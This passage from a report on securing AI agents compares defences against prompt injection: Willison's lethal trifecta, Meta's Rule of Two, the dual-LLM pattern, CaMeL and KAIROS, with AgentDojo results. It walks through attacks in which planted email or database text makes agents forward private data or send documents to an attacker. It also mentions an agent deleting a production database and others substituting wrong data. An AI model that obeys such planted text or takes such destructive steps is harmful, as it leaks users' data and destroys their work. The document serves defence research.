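Using several lists makes double counting even easier. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index with more than 7,000 entries, maps every entry to both OWASP lists and two other frameworks. OWASP's own roundup for July to September 2026 also maps each incident to both of its lists. This makes cases easier to look up, but anyone who added the totals from the two lists would count the same incidents twice, and an incident that appears in both lists does not provide two independent pieces of evidence.

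A database could avoid much of this by recording triggers separately from faults in the grant, as OWASP's definition of Excessive Agency does. It would list model error as the trigger for Replit and excessive permissions as one of the faults, and it would list indirect prompt injection as the trigger for EchoLeak. People could still disagree about whether Copilot's grant was excessive, but this would no longer change the number of prompt injections counted. The database should also report how many incidents have each combination of trigger and fault, since separate totals can't show how often an attacker needed an excess grant to succeed.

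## Defences when the agent needs the permissions it has

The sales assistant that told a stranger about other customers' discounts needed all the tools and permissions it had. Its job is to read enquiries, look things up in the company's mailbox and reply. Any enquiry could come from an attacker, the mailbox contains private information, and a reply can carry that information out of the company. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing which actions are authorised. The sales assistant's credential has to allow replies to strangers, so something else must determine which replies are acceptable.

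### Rules that forbid the combination

One response is not to build such an agent. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of the following:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry data out.

The last of these includes email, web requests, images and links, which can leak data in the ways described earlier. A single package of tools may provide the whole combination. For example, GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which an attacker can write. It could also read private code repositories and publish what it found there in proposed code changes.

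Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers reported such attacks. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data left. Users who connect tools from different suppliers have no vendor to do this for them, so he advises them to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker will look for the other 5%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that filters and models trained to resist injection both remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

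Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third item because it includes changing state. A mail agent that can read strangers' messages and delete mail, but cannot send anything, avoids the lethal trifecta. It still has all of Meta's properties, and a malicious email could make it empty the mailbox.

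Meta illustrates the rule with an assistant called Email-Bot, which a spam message instructs to forward the user's private mail. Each way of following the rule stops the attack but takes something away from the user:

| Properties kept | Restriction | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from anyone new |
| A and C | Has no access to private data | Answers that depend on the inbox |
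| A and B | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Automatic replies to new correspondents |

The sales assistant can't do its job under any of these restrictions unless a person checks its drafts. Meta accepts that some tasks need all three properties and requires supervision for them, through human approval or another reliable check. The Rule of Two therefore permits the sales assistant, which Willison's advice would exclude, but it relies on the person approving the drafts to pay attention. Meta acknowledges that a compliant design can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning, and concedes that the rule fits poorly with agents that work in the background.

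An agent can also change its properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it gains that access. Malicious text from the web may still be in the model's input, but it can no longer make the agent send anything out.

Developers can only apply the rule correctly if they know what the agent can reach. Cline's issue-reading agent had no direct access to the credentials for publishing the product, but an attacker could get to them through the shared cache. A reviewer who looked only at direct access might have concluded that the agent lacked property B.

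### Two models and a controller

Another approach keeps the agent's permissions but prevents outsiders' text from choosing its actions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between a privileged model, which can call tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the following happens:

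1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores the text under the name $VAR1.
3. The privileged model, which sees only that name, asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the actual text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller puts the summary on the user's screen.

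If the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot forward anything. It might write a false summary, but the privileged model never reads the summary. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "complaint". The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

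Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. Text shown to the user could also persuade them to copy private data into a malicious website.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another gap. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then calls the right tools in the right order but sends the document to the attacker.

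### One mail request in CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers' system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), closes this gap by recording where each value came from. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to the data. These tags are CaMeL's "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's, they describe data and do not themselves give access to a resource.

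Suppose an employee types: "Find the delivery contact in the supplier's latest email and send them our open orders." A simplified program for this invented request might be:

```
message = latest_email(sender="supplier")
contact = ask_quarantined("Who handles deliveries?", message, EmailAddress)
orders = read_file("open_orders")
send_email(to=contact, body=orders)
```

CaMeL handles it as follows:

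1. The privileged model writes all four lines from the employee's request alone, before the application opens the email.
2. The interpreter fetches the message and tags it as coming from outside the company.
3. The quarantined model reads the message and has to return an email address, not free text. The interpreter gives "contact" the same outside tag, because the address came from the message.
4. The interpreter reads the order list and tags it with the people who may see it, here the employees and the supplier's known contacts.
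5. Before sending, the interpreter runs the policy for send_email. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe such a policy as a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

In this example, the policy allows the call only if the recipient is someone who may read the order list. The outcome depends on what the supplier's email contains:

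| Content of the email | What happens |
|---|---|
| Address of a known contact | The assistant sends the orders |
| Instruction to forward the whole inbox | Nothing gets forwarded, because the program has no line for it |
| Attacker's address, presented as the delivery contact | The policy blocks the call or the employee has to approve it |
| Address of a genuine new contact | The policy blocks the call or the employee has to approve it |

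The last two rows have the same outcome because the tags record only that the address came from an email, not whether it is genuine. A person still has to decide, but with the tags, the approval request can show that the address came from the supplier's email.

Keeping this record of origins, known as provenance tracking, also helps with the forged invoice described earlier, which contained no instructions for a filter to find. The attacker's account number reaches the payment tool with a tag showing it came from an incoming document. A policy could then require the number to match an account the company has already saved for that supplier.

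### The sales enquiry again

Tags for permitted readers can stop the leak by the sales assistant, even though every tool and permission it used was necessary. Suppose that only the sender and recipients of an email may read it, and that the assistant bases its reply to a stranger on the stranger's message and on another customer's correspondence. A cautious system lets someone read the combined result only if they may read everything that went into it:

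readers(reply) = {employee, stranger} ∩ {employee, customer} = {employee}

The stranger isn't in the resulting set, so the interpreter refuses to send the reply. The mail server would have allowed it, because it checks only whether the employee may send mail. CaMeL checks whether the recipient may see the information, which is the check that matters in a confused-deputy attack by a third party.

The same rule would block some useful replies. If an honest customer asks whether other buyers have solved a technical problem, the answer also draws on other people's mail. The company would have to approve each such reply or write a policy for the kinds of information it will share. The CaMeL paper acknowledges, in a passage that Willison quotes, that users have to write and maintain the policies and that frequent requests for approval can tire them.

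The fixed program also limits what the assistant can do. It can loop through new enquiries, sort them into categories and follow a prepared branch for each, but if a customer's message calls for a step that the privileged model didn't anticipate, the assistant cannot take it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, note that untrusted data cannot add a new branch but can still influence which prepared branch runs, which they call branch steering. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the privileged model still has to plan its loops and branches in advance.

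### Results on AgentDojo

CaMeL's designers wrote that their approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Later tests support this claim for security but not for usefulness. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases with three agent models:

| Agent model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL |
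|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

With GPT-4.1, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without the defence. The drop with Llama looks small only because that model completed few tasks to begin with.

Hempel and colleagues built a competing system, ran each configuration once and had nobody available to approve blocked actions. In real use, an employee could approve some of those actions and the agent would finish more tasks. They also measured 11.5% successful attacks against Progent with GPT-4.1, while Progent's own developers reported 1.0%, though the two tests used different setups. But another competitor's comparison, *SecureClaw* (2026), found much the same pattern for CaMeL. None of the 629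 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, which is hard to reconcile with either re-run.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped to design CaMeL, give a better idea of how much of the loss comes from the fixed program. They switched off the policies, so no check on a tool call's data could block it. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents carry out together, CaMeL still lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the agent discovered partway through that it needed a step its program didn't contain. Stronger models seem to anticipate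 more of these steps, so the loss may continue to shrink.

A low attack success rate means little without the task completion rate. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested one of AgentDojo's own defences, which filters the list of tools the agent can use, on the benchmark's banking tasks with DeepSeek-chat. The filter reduced the attack success rate from an already low 4.3% to zero, but task completion fell from 86.6% to 25.0%.

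### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each agent uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a main agent, a database agent and a messaging agent. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and an attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database.

The database agent and the main agent both treated the retrieved text as untrusted, so the instruction had no effect on their programs. But the main agent inserted its summary into a written request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the planted instruction, added a line to its program and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted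 as it passes from one agent to the next.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, separates each request between agents into instructions and data. The instructions may not include anything a tool returned. The data keeps its tags, and the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read it. The main agent could then write "send the provided content to the recipient" and pass the summary separately.

The team divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against agents using CaMeL separately involved boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even with no defence, but the researchers warn against concluding that it is immune, because in a large public competition stronger attacks succeeded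 against every frontier model tested.

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee also depends on the interpreter tagging everything correctly. Other researchers have shown that CaMeL's interpreter can miss indirect influence. For example, a value may keep a trusted tag even though an untrusted condition determined whether the program changed it. The current version of Multi-CaMeL has the same flaw.

### Enforcing policy while the agent runs

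CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around CaMeL's interpreter. Runtime policy enforcement can leave the agent largely unchanged and check its actions as they happen. Progent does this for tool calls, but a script that the agent writes and runs may take actions that never appear as tool calls.

KAIROS, the system built by Hempel and colleagues, therefore runs the whole agent in a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software. Every change to the user's files and every network request has to pass through a monitor outside it. The monitor handles each action in one of three ways:

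- It refuses the action if a rule forbids it.
- It releases the action if the values that steer it, such as the recipient or the command, come from trusted sources and its destination may receive the data.
- It defers the decision in all other cases.

Deferral is useful because an attack's first step can look like ordinary work. Suppose a coding agent follows an online guide and installs a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the project. Many legitimate projects use such scripts. KAIROS keeps the script in a temporary copy of the files while the agent continues. If the script later tries to send out a private key, the monitor blocks the request, and a reviewer, by default another language model, can discard the script before it reaches the real project. Deferral doesn't work when the agent needs a reply before it can continue, such as the contents of a web page, so the reviewer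 must decide on those requests immediately.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as without a defence. When the monitor refused every doubtful action instead of consulting the reviewer, the attack rate hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. The reviewer is a weak point because it is a language model that reads untrusted text. In a separate test on a smaller model, an attacker that rewrote its instructions after failures succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The attacks that still worked involved tasks in which the user told the agent to follow a document, so the reviewer mistook the attacker's text in that document for authorised instructions.

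These results come from the system's own developers. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so its tests covered KAIROS's policy and reviewer but not the virtual machine around a real agent.

Any such policy depends on details that are easy to get wrong. *The Same Zero* describes a gate that checked arguments with names such as "recipient" and "to", while AgentDojo's mail tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so a rule about who may receive mail would have missed those fields.

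Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks a CaMeL program before any of it runs. This allows rules about the order of steps, which CaMeL's separate checks on each call cannot easily express. Suppose a security team's agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident-response team approves. In simplified notation, the rule is

AG(disconnected ⇒ approved)

where AG means "in every state along every possible path through the program". If the checker finds a path that breaks the rule, it returns that path, and the privileged model can add the missing approval step. The agent then doesn't spend an hour investigating an alert before discovering that it lacks permission for the last step. The checker simplifies loops, so it will sometimes reject a safe program.

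### The Agent Control Standard

Developers currently have to fit such checks to each agent platform separately. Microsoft notes that general policy engines can decide whether to allow an action but don't model an agent's loop, so they don't determine when to check or what information to collect. Enforcement ends up scattered across prompts, application code and separate filters.

According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how agent platforms expose middleware hooks, which are points in the agent's loop where outside code can inspect or stop what happens next. It is an attempt at a common interface, so that a company could write a policy once and use it with agents from several suppliers. The standard appeared in May 2026 as an open-source project that no single company owns, according to its launch announcement on Business Wire. OWASP announced in September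 that it had received the project as a donation.

The standard is still at an early stage. Pillar Security, a company that contributed to version 0.1.0, says it has a small mandatory core and optional layers for features such as monitoring and data-lineage tracking, which records where data came from. A policy like CaMeL's needs that record. A platform could therefore comply with the standard without providing the information needed to determine whether a recipient's address came from the employee or from a stranger's email. The hooks also enforce only what the policy contains, so somebody still has to decide which actions to forbid.

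Microsoft has published a separate Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated to ACS, so developers comparing products that claim to support "ACS" need to check which one the supplier means.

### Honest mistakes on trusted requests

Provenance tracking offers little protection when the request is genuine and the data is trustworthy but the model makes a mistake. Suppose an employee asks a CaMeL-based assistant to delete old contract drafts. The privileged model writes a program that deletes every file in the contracts folder with "draft" in its name, including a signed contract that somebody saved as "draft_final_signed".

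The instruction came from the employee, the file names came from the company's own document store, and the employee has permission to delete the files. Every tag is correct, so a policy based on tags allows the deletion. KAIROS would also allow it, unless a rule specifically forbade it. Both systems prevent an outsider from changing the plan, but in this case the original plan was wrong.

A fixed plan can make some errors harder to catch. In several of the AssetOpsBench tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one instead. The main agent had written its program before the answer arrived, and the program sometimes continued with the wrong data. An ordinary agent would at least have read the answer before choosing its next step.

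Tags do catch one kind of accident. If the model attaches a salary file to a message for a customer, the interpreter blocks the message because the customer isn't one of the file's permitted readers, whatever caused the mistake. A rule that requires approval before any deletion, or allows at most five deletions an hour, also works regardless of the cause. So do most of OWASP's remedies for Excessive Agency, but Meta states that the Rule of Two doesn't protect against agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted the production database without any known influence from an outsider's text.

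The table compares how the defences handle an honest mistake and a confused-deputy attack. The ratings are judgements based on how each defence works, not measured results.

| Defence | Model's mistake on a trusted request | Confused-deputy attack | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools and narrower scopes | Removes harmful actions that the job doesn't need | Removes the same actions | Little, until it removes something the job needs |
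| Running tools under the user's identity | Limits damage to what the user can reach | Stops users from borrowing the agent's access, but not strangers from exploiting the user's | Some jobs need more access than the user has |
| Approval gate | Works if the approver notices the mistake | Works if the approver notices the attack | Delay and attention |
| Delayed or reversible actions | Works if someone notices in time | Can reverse a deletion, but not a leak | Slower or more complicated operations |
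| Filters and trained resistance | Little effect | Stop many attacks, but not determined attackers | Some harmless content blocked |
| Avoiding the lethal trifecta, or the Rule of Two | Little effect, unless it removes the action or adds supervision | Breaks the route from malicious text to the worst harm | Lost features or constant supervision |
| Dual-LLM pattern | Little effect | Stops untrusted text from choosing tools, but not from changing their arguments | More complicated software |
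| CaMeL | Little effect, except on some accidental disclosures | Protects the plan and checks the data, as far as the policies are right | Fewer completed tasks, and policies to maintain |
| Runtime rules on specific actions | Stop whatever the rules forbid | Stop the same actions | Rules to write and keep up to date |
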